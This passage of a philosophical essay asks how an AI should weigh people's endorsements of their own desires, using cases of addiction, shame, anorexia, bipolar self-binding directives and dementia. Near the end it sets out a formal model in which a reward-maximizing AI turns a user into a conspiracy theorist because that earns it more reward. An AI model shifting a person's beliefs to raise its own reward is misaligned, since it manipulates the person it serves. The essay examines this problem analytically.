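An AI that could read people much better than these systems do might be able to tell Brown's six viewers apart by their expressions, their history and a short conversation. If Dana spoke of her craving with disgust most mornings and never mentioned her health, it could infer that her repudiation probably did not depend on her mistake about her liver. It could ask fewer questions and time them better. After her accident, when she could no longer answer, it would at least have a good record of what she had thought.

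Yet researchers can check such a reader only against what people say or do, because nobody has a separate record of what people endorse. The accuracy figures above all measure how well a prediction matches somebody's answer, label or later behaviour. An AI that predicted Mira's answers perfectly would know that she would call the videos both a great match for her interests and barely worth her time, but it would still have to decide which of those answers, if either, was about endorsement.

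People also use the same words to mean different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied 1,500 short answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, but some people meant that the AI should cite sources, others that it should rely on experts, and a few that it should be willing to give unpopular views. Two human readers sorted a sample of the answers by the values expressed in them and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with a human reader on the same sample was slightly higher, at 0.55. Even a better model could not agree fully with both readers, because they sorted some answers differently.

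With one person, an AI can at least ask what she meant. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that asks a user about health and learns that the user means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. But they also argue that choosing good questions requires some prior idea of what values are. There are endless comparisons an AI could ask for. To find out whether someone values integrity, it would have to ask about particular conflicts, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, and it could not pick those conflicts without already understanding integrity.

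Economists have proposed filtering out bad evidence, such as choices that people make while addicted. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone must then decide which conditions count as distorting, as with idealization.

A similar problem arises when an AI describes a desire to the person who has it. Dana's craving is a desire for the drug, but it may also be a desire for relief, or for one evening without thinking about work. She might reject it under the first description and endorse it under the last. The AI could let her choose among the three, but it would have written the descriptions itself, and she might accept one that had never occurred to her.

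People can also be wrong about themselves, and an AI's account of them can make this worse. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed keeps showing her material for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she is behaving like a conservative and starts seeing less of her conservative relatives. But the system chose the material because of her neighbourhood, so Farah is trying to overcome a part of herself that may not exist. Explaining why she was shown the material would have prevented the mistake.

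Brown argues that people can still use what such systems suggest about them, by treating it as a reason to ask themselves a question and then answering it themselves. This is a reply to the philosopher Casey Doyle, who has objected to deferring to machines about one's own mind, as when someone announces that they are angry because their wristband reported it. An AI that suspects Dana is ashamed of her craving can follow Brown's advice by telling her what it has noticed and asking whether that is how she feels.

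To tell reliably what Dana endorses, the AI would also need to know a great deal about her. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) warns that a fuller and more readable profile may give users more control but also be a more invasive record of their lives. Dana might want help with her craving and still not want an AI to study her face every morning for signs of disgust. If she prefers not to be observed, she may have to accept some mistakes about what she endorses. The AI can ask her how much observation she is willing to allow.

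## Why a desire about a desire should prevail

Suppose the AI knows for certain that Dana craves the drug and wishes she did not. It still needs a reason to side with the wish, since both are her desires. Calling the wish "higher" does not provide one, because the word has two meanings here, as Peeters (2016) points out in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. A second-order desire is higher in that it is about another desire. Frankfurt also treats it as having more authority, but nothing in its definition supports that.

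### Watson's objection

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) gives the classic statement of the problem. Frankfurt had held that people make a desire more truly their own by having a second-order volition in its favour. Watson asked why anyone must care about their second-order volitions. They are "simply desires", so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of desires involved. Dana's craving at first conflicted with her desire to keep her job. Once she also wants the craving not to move her, the conflict involves three desires, and Frankfurt's account gives no reason why the third should settle it.

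In Dana's case, an AI that accepted this objection would set λ to zero and count her wish as one more desire. Locking the drug away would satisfy the wish, because the craving could no longer move her to take it. If the wish had a strength of 3, locking the drug away would score 8 and supplying it would still score 12. The wish would need a strength of more than 7 to change the outcome, and it would then win because of its strength, regardless of its content.

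If Dana has a third-order desire to keep her wish, that does not by itself confirm the wish's authority, because the third-order desire is just another desire and the same question arises about it. Watson noted that a person can be a wanton at any level, with no concern for which of their second-order or third-order desires wins. *Frankfurt II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, adds the possibility that someone has implanted the desires with a microchip or by hypnotism. We would doubt that a person acting on an implanted second-order desire was free, and a third-order desire in its favour would not reassure us if it came from the same chip.

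Few people have third-order desires and hardly anyone has fourth-order ones, so this regress would not keep an AI calculating forever. But the AI still needs a reason to respect the level at which a person happens to stop.

### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but he also thought that a *decisive commitment* could properly end the series. When people identify decisively with a first-order desire, he said, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. If Dana sides with her desire to stay sober in this way, it is pointless to ask whether she wants to want to side with it, because her commitment already settles all such questions.

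Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher does not explain why the level at which one stops has authority. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also thinks the solution seems makeshift, and compares it to Bertrand Russell's attempt to keep paradoxes out of logic by banning the expressions that produced them. The reply also creates a problem for the hierarchy. Watson argued that if commitment gives a desire its authority, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action. Dana could commit herself to staying sober without forming any view of her desires, so her second-order volition would be unnecessary.

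By 1987 Frankfurt agreed that a desire does not gain authority merely by being of a higher order. He also recognised that people's second-order volitions can conflict with one another, and he looked for the authority in *wholehearted* commitment, which leaves no such conflict. His argument, as Rostbøll reconstructs it, relies on a comparison with arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the total as often as they like, but stopping is not arbitrary once they have no doubt left and expect every further accurate check to give the same answer. Similarly, a commitment is decisive if the person believes no further accurate inquiry would require them to change their mind. By making such a commitment, Dana would make her desire to stay sober fully her own.

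The comparison works for sums because there is a correct total to find. If Dana examines her repudiation ten times and approves each time, she may only be consulting the same attitude repeatedly, just as a faulty scale shows the same wrong weight every time you step on it. Her confidence shows that the attitude is stable, which an AI might reasonably value, but members of a sect can be just as confident.

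Basing authority on decisions has also drawn objections. Rostbøll cites Bratman's point that people can make decisions they do not identify with. Dana might resolve to give up the drug after a row with her brother, and find the next morning that the resolution feels like his. Peeters draws on another objection, by the philosopher David Velleman, about a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man. This man both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman suggested that the effort to disown the hatred made him ill, and that Frankfurt prescribes the same effort as a cure for divided feelings. Frankfurt answered that identification, unlike repression, does not hide a desire from consciousness.

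Peeters sides with Velleman and describes a student who envies a classmate's better grade. The student embraces his desire to congratulate the classmate and disowns his desire to injure him, perhaps mainly because he wants to look like a good loser to others and to himself. Peeters concludes that identifying with some of one's desires always involves self-deception. That goes too far, because Dana can reject her craving while admitting that it is hers. But an AI should consider that a person who disowns a desire may be describing how they would like to be seen.

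In 1992 Frankfurt replaced decision with *satisfaction*. People are satisfied with an attitude when they have no interest in changing it, a state that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This absence doesn't require a further attitude, so the regress never starts. Dana does not have to think or decide anything about her wish to be free of the craving, as long as she feels no resistance to that wish.

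Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt escapes the regress only by making satisfied people resemble wantons, who do not care about their will. Frankfurt says satisfied people may know that they could improve their condition without any sacrifice, and not care. To distinguish them from wantons, he adds that their lack of restlessness must come from understanding and evaluating their condition. But he also says that satisfaction involves no judgement about whether a change would be desirable, and it is hard to see how anyone could evaluate their condition without making such a judgement.

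Satisfaction can also have poor causes. After her tenth failed attempt to quit, Dana might come to approve of her craving because she is too tired to keep fighting it. If no part of her resisted this new attitude, Frankfurt's account would give an AI no clear reason to distrust her approval.

### Watson's appeal to values

Watson himself gives the authority to values instead of second-order desires. For him, people's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good and defensible life.

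A person can want something without thinking it good. Watson describes a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees nothing good in the injury, not even a small benefit that other considerations outweigh. A man who believes his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil likewise sees nothing good in them. By contrast, someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him may think he is giving up something good.

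This contrast shows a fault in the filter rule, which drops every repudiated desire from the sum. The rule treats the squash player correctly. But if the celibate man does not want his sexual desires to move him, it drops those too, although he would consider going without sex a real loss. Dana could resemble either of them. She might see nothing good in the drug, or she might think her evenings on it are lovely but not worth losing her job.

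Watson also explains that people can have a reason to get rid of a desire even when they think its object worthless, because an unsatisfied desire can cause suffering and get in the way of other things. Satisfying the desire is one way to get rid of it, and he mentions tranquilizers and cold showers as others. If Dana sees no value in the drug, her discomfort gives the AI a reason to relieve her, but no reason to prefer a dose to a treatment that would relieve her equally well.

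Values can stop the regress because they are the standards by which a person ranks competing desires, not more desires to be ranked. People can question any of their values, but only by relying on other values, and nobody can reject all of them at once and still have a point of view. Second-order volitions then follow from judgements about what to do. Dana thinks it better to keep her job than to take the drug, and for the same reasons she wants her desire to stay sober to prevail.

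A drawback of Watson's answer is that endorsement loses its special authority. An AI that accepted this answer would ask Dana what she thinks is worth doing, and would use her feelings about the craving only as evidence of that. It would also have to distinguish values from attitudes that merely sound like them. Watson considers people whose upbringing has left them with an aversion to divorce. They may call divorce wicked and feel guilty at the idea, yet see no justification for continuing their own marriage. In his view, they do not value staying married, even though they use moral language about it. He admits that valuing is hard to define in a non-trivial way and hard to detect from behaviour.

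A desire can also affect a person's judgement while it lasts. Dana might sincerely call the drug worthwhile at midnight and regret that judgement the next morning. By Watson's standard of what a person judges in a cool moment, the AI should believe what she says in the morning. That is reasonable, but it is a small idealization. Watson later conceded that people can willingly do what they do not judge best. For example, someone who stays up until three to finish a bad thriller may think it foolish and still be entirely in favour of doing it.

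### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman agrees with Watson that one desire has no authority over another just by being about it. He keeps the hierarchy but puts policies at the top. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his essay collection *Structures of Agency* traces the argument to the function of intentions. Intentions are parts of plans, and plans connect a person's present with their past and future. If you intend on Monday to see a doctor on Friday, your intention refers to something you yourself will do, and on Friday you carry out what you decided on Monday. In theories that descend from John Locke, psychological connections of this kind make someone the same person over time. Beliefs and desires can last just as long, but in Bratman's view they don't have to refer forwards and backwards as intentions do.

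A *self-governing policy* is a general plan about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. Such policies do much to unify a person's life, so Bratman argues that a person is in control when these policies control their desires.

On this account, Dana's repudiation has authority if it has become her policy. She might have resolved to give the craving no weight, and then told her friends, changed her route home and turned down a job in a bar. A wish she has only on bad mornings does not have this authority. Bratman's reply is the most useful one for an AI because it suggests what evidence to look for. It could even supply a value for λ, since a policy can set how much weight a desire gets. People do adopt policies of giving a craving no weight, which would set λ at 1, but they don't adopt policies of giving it a weight of 46 percent.

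In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman holds that people govern themselves over a period only if they govern themselves at each relevant moment within it. Ulysses, tied to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens, manages himself successfully but does not govern himself while they sing. An AI that keeps the key to Dana's cabinet until Monday, at her request, similarly helps her manage herself. She may be glad of that, but if she wants to govern herself, she needs help that leaves her able to refuse the drug when the cabinet is open.

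The review raises several doubts about the theory. Bratman says little in defence of the Lockean view on which it depends. It is also unclear how much a policy excludes. A policy of giving no weight to your desire for revenge rules out reasoning from "I want revenge", but perhaps not from "revenge is justified", which does not mention the desire. Dana could likewise follow her policy of ignoring her craving and still take the drug because she thinks she has earned it. Policies can also conflict with beliefs about what is good. A parent may give more weight to their own child's welfare than to that of two other children, while believing that the other two together matter more. Bratman wants to allow for this, but the reviewer cannot see why his account would not make it irrational.

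A more serious problem for an AI is that people can organise their lives around attitudes that harm them. Tobias, who wishes he did not love playing the violin, might plan his whole week to avoid hearing music.

### Harriet's two desires

Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not have it. We naturally imagine an ideal Harriet who has lost the sadism and kept the wish, which shows part of the appeal of second-order desires. But Carlsmith asks why the wish should win, since both are just desires. He has the same doubt about the demand for consistency. Wanting one's desires to be consistent is one more desire, and it is not obvious why it should eliminate the others.

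We can test how much our judgment of Harriet's case depends on the order of her desires by swapping their contents, so that the first-order desire is the decent one. Suppose she feels compassion for a struggling co-worker and wishes she didn't, because she admires ruthless people. She may be as committed to this wish as to the original one, as satisfied with it, and as firm in her policies. Yet few of us would want an AI to rid her of her compassion, so our confidence in the original case must have come at least partly from our opinion of sadism.

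Some evidence suggests that people judge in this way. The blog of Oxford University Press (2015) discusses a study by George Newman, Joshua Knobe and Paul Bloom, in which some people thought a man's feelings revealed who he was deep down. Their prior moral views appeared to determine what they counted as his true self. An AI that learned from such judgements which of Harriet's attitudes were "really" hers might therefore be applying other people's morality to her rather than caring for her on her own terms.

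### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

Huck, in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), resembles the compassionate Harriet. He helps Jim escape from slavery, though he has grown up believing that this is theft from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets out to report Jim, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he cannot bring himself to do it and lies to protect Jim. He thinks he has done wrong out of weakness.

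Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, compared Huck's conscience with that of Heinrich Himmler, the leader of the SS. On Bennett's reading, both felt some sympathy for other people and held a bad morality that opposed it, but only Huck let his sympathy override his morality.

Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement *akrasia*. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, discuss *inverse akrasia*, in which the action is right and the judgement is wrong. They argue that people who act this way can deserve praise, and that theories which locate the "real self" in reflective reason or higher-order volitions cannot explain why. On their "whole self" view, an action deserves more praise or blame when the attitudes behind it are better integrated into the agent's personality. Well-integrated attitudes are deep and do not conflict with other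 deep attitudes. It makes no difference whether they are about the world or about other desires. According to *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, the thought behind such views is that what people truly care about may reveal more about them than their misguided judgements do, even if they never endorsed what moved them.

An AI could adapt this idea by asking how deep each of a person's attitudes is and how well it fits with the others. Huck's loyalty to Jim comes from weeks of shared danger and fits with his general dislike of cruelty. His belief about theft is sincere but has much less to do with the other things he cares about, so the AI would help him hide Jim.

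Huck is an imperfect example, however. He thinks his desire to help Jim is wrong, but he may not want to be rid of it. He decides that he would feel no better if he had handed Jim over. This makes him more like Ruth, who thinks envy is a vice but is content with her own, than like Dana. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke 2020) argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, does not support the lessons that Bennett and Arpaly draw from it. Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. That is fair if her point is only that such a person could exist, but anyone designing an AI would also want to know how common such people are. Much of our certainty about what a helper should do also comes from Jim's claim to freedom, which does not depend on what Huck thinks of his own desires.

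The whole-self view would also serve people badly when they are trying to change. A man who has been selfish for forty years might begin to wish he were not. His selfishness is deep and fits with nearly everything else about him, while his wish is new and isolated, so an AI that supported his best-integrated attitudes would help him stay selfish. Dana's craving, too, may be connected to her friendships and happy memories, while her wish to lose it may be three weeks old.

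### Endorsements that come from shame or illness

Martin is a gay man whose family and church taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men. He sincerely wants to lose it. To set aside questions about methods, suppose an AI could remove the attraction without affecting him in any other way. An AI that simply followed his endorsements would treat his attraction as it treats Dana's craving.

Watson's account might protect Martin. If he sees nothing wrong with other gay men and cannot say what is bad about his own desires, then his shame resembles the inherited aversion to divorce and does not express his values. But Martin may have thought hard about his religion and concluded that such desires are wrong, in which case the repudiation does express his values. If it is also wholehearted and governs his plans, neither Frankfurt's accounts nor Bratman's would give the AI a reason to doubt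 it.

The AI could still ask Martin what would have to change for him to feel differently. If he said that he would be content with his desires if his parents accepted them, the AI would have learned that he mainly wants to keep his relationship with his parents. It could help him with that, or help him find people who would accept him, and leave his attraction alone. If he said that nothing would change his mind, the question would not have helped.

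Illness can instead lead someone to endorse a desire that harms them. Suppose Ines has anorexia and is glad that she wants to starve. She regards this wish as the most disciplined part of her and rejects her hunger, a first-order desire that would keep her alive.

All the accounts of authority have difficulty with Ines. An AI that took her endorsement as final would help her to die, yet she has made a commitment and feels no restlessness about it. In what seems to her a cool moment, she describes self-denial as part of a good life. Her rules organise her days as thoroughly as any self-governing policy could. Even the whole-self view may fail, because after several years of illness the wish to starve could be among her deepest attitudes and conflict with few of the others.

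### Asking how the endorsement came about

The usual repair is to add a condition on how a person came to have the attitude. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes "structural" theories, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, from "procedural" ones, such as those of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, and presents them as two responses to the regress. A procedural theory can stop the regress because an attitude formed in the right way does not need a higher attitude to justify it. The condition would also apply to attitudes that an AI had helped to produce.

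Rostbøll favours adding requirements of this sort and takes five from the philosopher Richard Double. He tests them on the willing addict, who is delighted with his craving:

- *Self-knowledge* means having true beliefs about one's own mental states. The addict may think he takes the drug only because he approves of it, when he has in fact adjusted his approval to a desire he could not resist.
- *Reasonability* is the motivation to examine one's beliefs and desires critically. The addict lacks it if his approval is itself a result of the addiction.
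- *Intelligence* is skill in gaining and using knowledge. An addict lacks it if he knows that the drug causes early death, wants to live more than he wants the drug, and still endorses the addiction without noticing the contradiction.
- *Efficacy* is the power to control one's mental states and choices.
- *Unity* requires that a single agent meet all the other conditions.

These requirements give the AI a reason to doubt Ines's endorsement. If starvation has affected her thinking, her approval of starving may be a product of the illness, like the addict's approval of his craving. They help less in Martin's case. None of the five conditions mentions shame, and he may know his own mind, have examined his desires critically for years, and reason well from what he believes.

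Christman's condition looks more promising for him. Roughly, an attitude meets it if the person would not have resisted the process that produced the attitude, had they paid attention to that process. But Martin might have watched the process at fifteen and approved, because he already trusted his preacher. To find someone who would object, the AI might have to imagine a Martin without the upbringing that led to that trust. No such person has existed, so the AI would have to choose which parts of Martin's childhood to remove, and it would again be choosing an idealization.

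The AI also has to decide which histories disqualify an endorsement. It cannot exclude every history that involves pressure or shame, because everyone's attitudes come partly from their upbringing. Dana may reject her craving largely because of her mother's horror of drugs. Harriet may reject her sadism because her parents made her ashamed of tormenting her little brother. If the AI disregarded every attitude that shame had produced, it would disregard Harriet's decency along with Martin's wish. To disregard only the attitudes produced by *misplaced* shame, it would need its own view of what people ought to be ashamed of.

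Making the test more or less strict does not remove the difficulty. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that minimal tests of rational self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples, while stronger tests exclude people who seem plainly autonomous. It proposes judging autonomy instead by whether a person's actions come from their substantive commitments. But Ines's devotion to self-denial looks like a substantive commitment, so the AI would still need to decide whether it should count.

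### A presumption in favour of the endorsement

Despite Watson's objection, the AI has reason to give Dana's wish more weight than her craving. She formed the wish knowing what it is like to live with the craving, whereas the craving is not a response to the wish. If the wish also guides her plans, help that supports it is more likely to fit with the rest of her life. These reasons justify favouring a person's endorsement or repudiation of a desire unless the AI has evidence against doing so, but they do not justify a rule that the higher desire always prevails.

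In the weighting rule, the AI could express such a presumption as a default value of λ, which it lowers when it doubts the attitude. Small doubts might then have large effects, because the AI supplies the drug once λ falls below about 0.54. If λ started at 0.6, a slight reduction would be enough, so the AI could give Dana the drug tonight because it suspected that she had merely absorbed her mother's horror of drugs as a child.

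It would be safer to let the strength of the presumption depend on what the AI proposes to do. Even if it is unclear how Dana came to reject her desire, her rejection is enough to justify offering her treatment, because she can decline. Permanently removing a desire requires much more confidence, since the person may later want it back. For Martin, the AI could respect his decision not to act on his attraction, help him talk to people of his faith who are not ashamed of such attractions, and refuse to erase desires he might later be glad to have. If he never changed his mind, this caution would have denied him something he sincerely wanted.

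The danger to Ines is close and she could not recover from it, so it should override the presumption. The AI should not help her to starve, whatever she thinks of her desire. Her endorsements cannot settle whether the AI may also have her fed against her will, which depends on principles about emergencies and consent. If the AI refuses to help her, it is acting on its own judgement about what is good for her, and it should tell her so instead of claiming that the real Ines agrees.

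## When a person's endorsements conflict

A presumption in favour of a person's views about their own desires doesn't help when those views conflict. Someone may hold two opposing views at once, or hold one in March and the other in June. Many of our wishes about desires also concern other people's desires, which raises a different difficulty. Even if the AI knows all these attitudes, it still has to decide which to act on.

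### Wanting to be more ambitious and more content

Priya is an architect with a small practice who enters one design competition a year and badly wants to win it. She wishes she wanted this more, because she admires architects whose work consumes them. She also wishes she wanted it less, because she would like to be happy with the practice she has. She has both wishes on the same afternoon, and both are about the same first-order desire.

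The weighting rule works badly in her case. Her two attitudes toward her desire to win cancel out, so the AI would count that desire at its ordinary strength, as if she had never thought about it. That is a reasonable stopgap, but it leaves out the fact that she is torn, which should make the AI much more careful about changing her.

Some of these conflicts disappear when the AI asks for detail. Priya might want more ambition at work and more contentment at home, or ambition until she is fifty and contentment afterwards. But the conflict remains if she answers that she would like to be both kinds of person all the time and knows she can't be.

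Frankfurt warned in 1971 that someone whose second-order desires conflict may have no second-order volition, because she has no settled preference about which first-order desire should move her. *Second-Order Volition and Conflict between Desires* (2012) argues that inner conflict generally lies between second-order volitions, and that Frankfurt therefore misdescribed his addicts. If that were right, Dana would have to partly endorse her craving. Some addicts probably do, but a person can also feel a strong pull towards something without approving of it at all.

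A third-order desire does not settle the conflict. Suppose Priya would like to be rid of her wish for more ambition because she suspects that she got it from a competitive father. The AI can learn from this what kind of help she might welcome, such as a conversation about her father. But Watson's question about why a higher desire should win applies here too, and she may also be grateful for the wish because it got her through her training.

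Often a third-order desire is only a wish for the conflict to end. Franklin and colleagues observe that people seem to want consistent ethical views, and classify this as a third-order preference. Such a preference would give Priya a reason to drop one of her two wishes, but no reason to drop either one in particular. Franklin and colleagues add that people often resolve conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and on how someone presents the issue. An AI that pressed Priya for an answer might therefore get one that she would not have given two days later.

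A person may not need to resolve the conflict. The philosophers Feldman and Hazlett define ambivalence as unresolved inconsistent desire, and argue that inconsistent desires can be fitting and that it can be reasonable to leave them unresolved. Priya's case supports them, because good buildings often take obsession and a person can miss much of life while obsessed. If the AI talked her out of one wish, she would be more consistent but might stop recognizing one of these truths.

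Kanwal and Tran are less tolerant of inner conflict. They propose a constraint for AI systems called "inner coherence", which limits how much disagreement may build up between the layers of a person's preferences. Their example is someone who works to support a family until the work undermines that commitment. Helping this person revise the goal makes sense, because a means has started to defeat its end. Neither of Priya's wishes is a means to the other. Both are also about what kind of person to be, so they belong to the same layer, and a measure of disagreement between layers would not detect the conflict between them. Extending the constraint to cover her case would give the AI a reason to take sides.

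Leaving Priya ambivalent has a drawback when a decision can't wait. If a large firm offers her a partnership and wants an answer by Friday, the AI can describe how each choice would probably affect her, ask the firm for more time if she agrees, and otherwise leave the decision with her. If she doesn't answer by Friday, she will keep her small practice without having chosen it, and the AI should at least warn her of this on Thursday.

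### Telling a change of mind from noise

People also give different answers at different times, and some of the differences mean very little. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same question changed about 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

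Some participants' preferences changed because they considered fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Others' preferences seemed to vary at random, perhaps because of tiredness or wandering attention. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither, and conclude that the answer depends on whether the person has adopted new values or the change is arbitrary.

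These were judgements about strangers, but people may be no steadier when they judge their own desires. If Dana gave an uncharacteristic answer one time in ten, an AI that acted at once on her latest answer could permanently remove a desire because of a slip. Asking again on several days would catch most slips. It would not help with people who, like some of the participants, come to rely on fewer considerations, because the AI would still have to judge whether they had worked out what matters or just grown bored.

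### Asking to be overruled

Some people know that their attitudes will change and say which ones they want others to follow. In a self-binding directive, a person instructs clinicians to overrule their refusal of treatment during a future episode of severe mental illness. Such directives suit bipolar disorder because its severe episodes tend to recur, and people who lose the ability to decide about treatment usually regain it afterwards.

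Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a 2017 survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who took part, 77 percent said it was definitely or probably a good idea for people to have their advance plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 10 percent said it definitely or probably was not, and nearly all the rest were neutral.

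Gergel and colleagues then studied the reasons 565 of these people gave in their own words. Of these, 463 (82 percent) were in favour, and 89 percent of those supporters said illness distorted their thinking. Some described becoming a different person. Only 13 percent of supporters mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time, and 8 percent mentioned benefits such as greater autonomy. One of them had given staff permission to detain them if necessary and wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

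About half of the 65 opponents raised practical problems, such as the risk of changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the plan. Twenty-six said their thinking during illness was valid too, and the same number objected that overruling them would damage their rights, autonomy or self-respect. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic, got important things done while manic, and expected a psychiatrist to press for treatment anyway.

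The survey has obvious weaknesses. Fewer than 6 percent of the mailing list responded, and the people who gave reasons were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question began by telling respondents that some people think self-binding is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly records whether people who are well think their well selves should prevail. One supporter admitted having held very different views when last detained.

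Still, many of them knew both states from experience. Of those who gave reasons, 62 percent had spent time in hospital for their mental health and 34 percent had been detained involuntarily. Compulsory treatment did not generally turn people against self-binding. Detention was more common among supporters (36 percent) than opponents (25 percent). In *Why have I not been told about this?*, a paper on the same survey, Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services.

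An AI with such a directive would know which of the person's conflicting endorsements to follow, but it would have to decide when the directive applied. Most respondents, whether they supported or opposed such directives, assumed that one would take effect only once the person could no longer make sound decisions about treatment, and supporters mostly expected that point to be clear. Twelve people worried about confirming that someone had reached it. The worry is greater with an AI that monitors a person closely, because it may detect an episode days before the person's judgement fails and might step in too early. A person could limit the AI's discretion by specifying in the directive which signs should trigger it, such as three nights without sleep followed by a large loan.

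### The contented patient who had refused treatment

People with bipolar disorder usually recover and can then complain about what others did, but people with dementia can't. *Dementia, identity and the role of friends* (Cowley, 2018) retells the case of Margo, which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed in 1993. Margo no longer recognises her family or remembers her life, but she seems full of childish delight. Dworkin imagines that she signed a refusal of life-saving treatment before her dementia. She now has pneumonia, which doctors could easily cure but which will kill her if untreated. Dworkin thought they should respect the refusal and let her die.

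*Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986) compares two explanations of why we let people make decisions that seem bad for them. On the *evidentiary* view, we do so because people usually know their own interests best. But we also let people smoke when they agree that they would be better off not smoking, which the evidentiary view can't explain. Dworkin prefers the *integrity* view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own sense of character and conviction. Someone with serious dementia has lost the capacity to do this, so on the integrity view her present choices no longer have the authority that autonomy gives. Decisions she made earlier about her whole life keep that authority. Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy*.

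Dworkin tested the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. In one version, he begs because he finds that he wants to live. Dworkin would give him the blood, even if the man were certain to be appalled the next day. In the other, he asks for blood while deranged by the accident that made it necessary, and Dworkin would refuse. The man would regret the transfusion in both versions, so regret can't explain the difference. Dworkin's answer depends on whether the man was still able to direct his own life when he changed his mind.

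Dworkin admitted that this has "austere consequences", because it could mean denying treatment to someone with dementia who pleads to live. People might be unable to bring themselves to do that, and might have good reasons not to, but he insisted that treating the patient would still violate her autonomy. He also limited precedent autonomy, in a way that matters for an AI, to actual past decisions that considered the present circumstances. A relative's opinion that refusing treatment would have been in character is not enough, because other people would then be shaping the patient's life for her.

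Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* explains that much of the dispute concerns two kinds of interest. Critical interests are in having a life that is good by one's own convictions, and experiential interests are in how life feels. Dworkin generally ranked critical interests higher, and a large part of Dresser's objection is to the distinction between the two kinds.

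Others have questioned whether Margo's present attitudes are as empty as Dworkin supposed. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes his claims that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. *Advance decisions in dementia* argues that such patients keep some right to have their present choices respected, because this gives them a sense of liberty. Another doubt is whether the woman who signed and the woman with pneumonia are the same person. Dworkin thought they were, and accepted that he would have to give up many of his conclusions if he was wrong.

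An AI guided by endorsements has some reason to side with Dworkin, because the directive was a considered judgement and Margo's delight is not. But the directive is a preference about her life as a whole, and when she signed it she did not yet have the simple desires that fill her days now. At most she repudiated them in advance, while Dana repudiates a craving she already has. Dana's wish deserved more trust than her craving partly because she knew what the craving was like. Margo had not yet lived with her present desires, whereas most of the bipolar patients who gave reasons for their views had already been in hospital. The AI therefore has a reason to treat her refusal as weaker evidence than a bipolar patient's directive. Dworkin would answer that she was deciding what sort of life to have had, not predicting how dementia would feel. To choose between these positions, the AI needs a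 view about what makes a life go well, and neither the earlier nor the present Margo can supply it.

### When the AI causes the change

In these cases illness changed the person. An AI can also change a person, and it then helps create the attitudes later used to judge its conduct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a formal model of this problem.

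Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and tries to maximize its total reward over some number of steps. The function that sets the rewards normally stays fixed. In their version, a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, the person has a "cognitive state" that determines how they would score each action, and the AI's actions can change that state. The person may therefore score the same action differently in different states. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

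Bob is the main example. In his natural state, he scores each step at 10 if the AI leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each step at 100 if the AI shows him more and −100 if it leaves him alone. If the AI then stops, he returns to his natural state. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him the theories earns 100. So the AI converts him if it plans three steps ahead, but not two.

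Carroll and colleagues compared this objective with seven others and applied them to the case of Derek, which is adapted from an example of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though the AI could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek |
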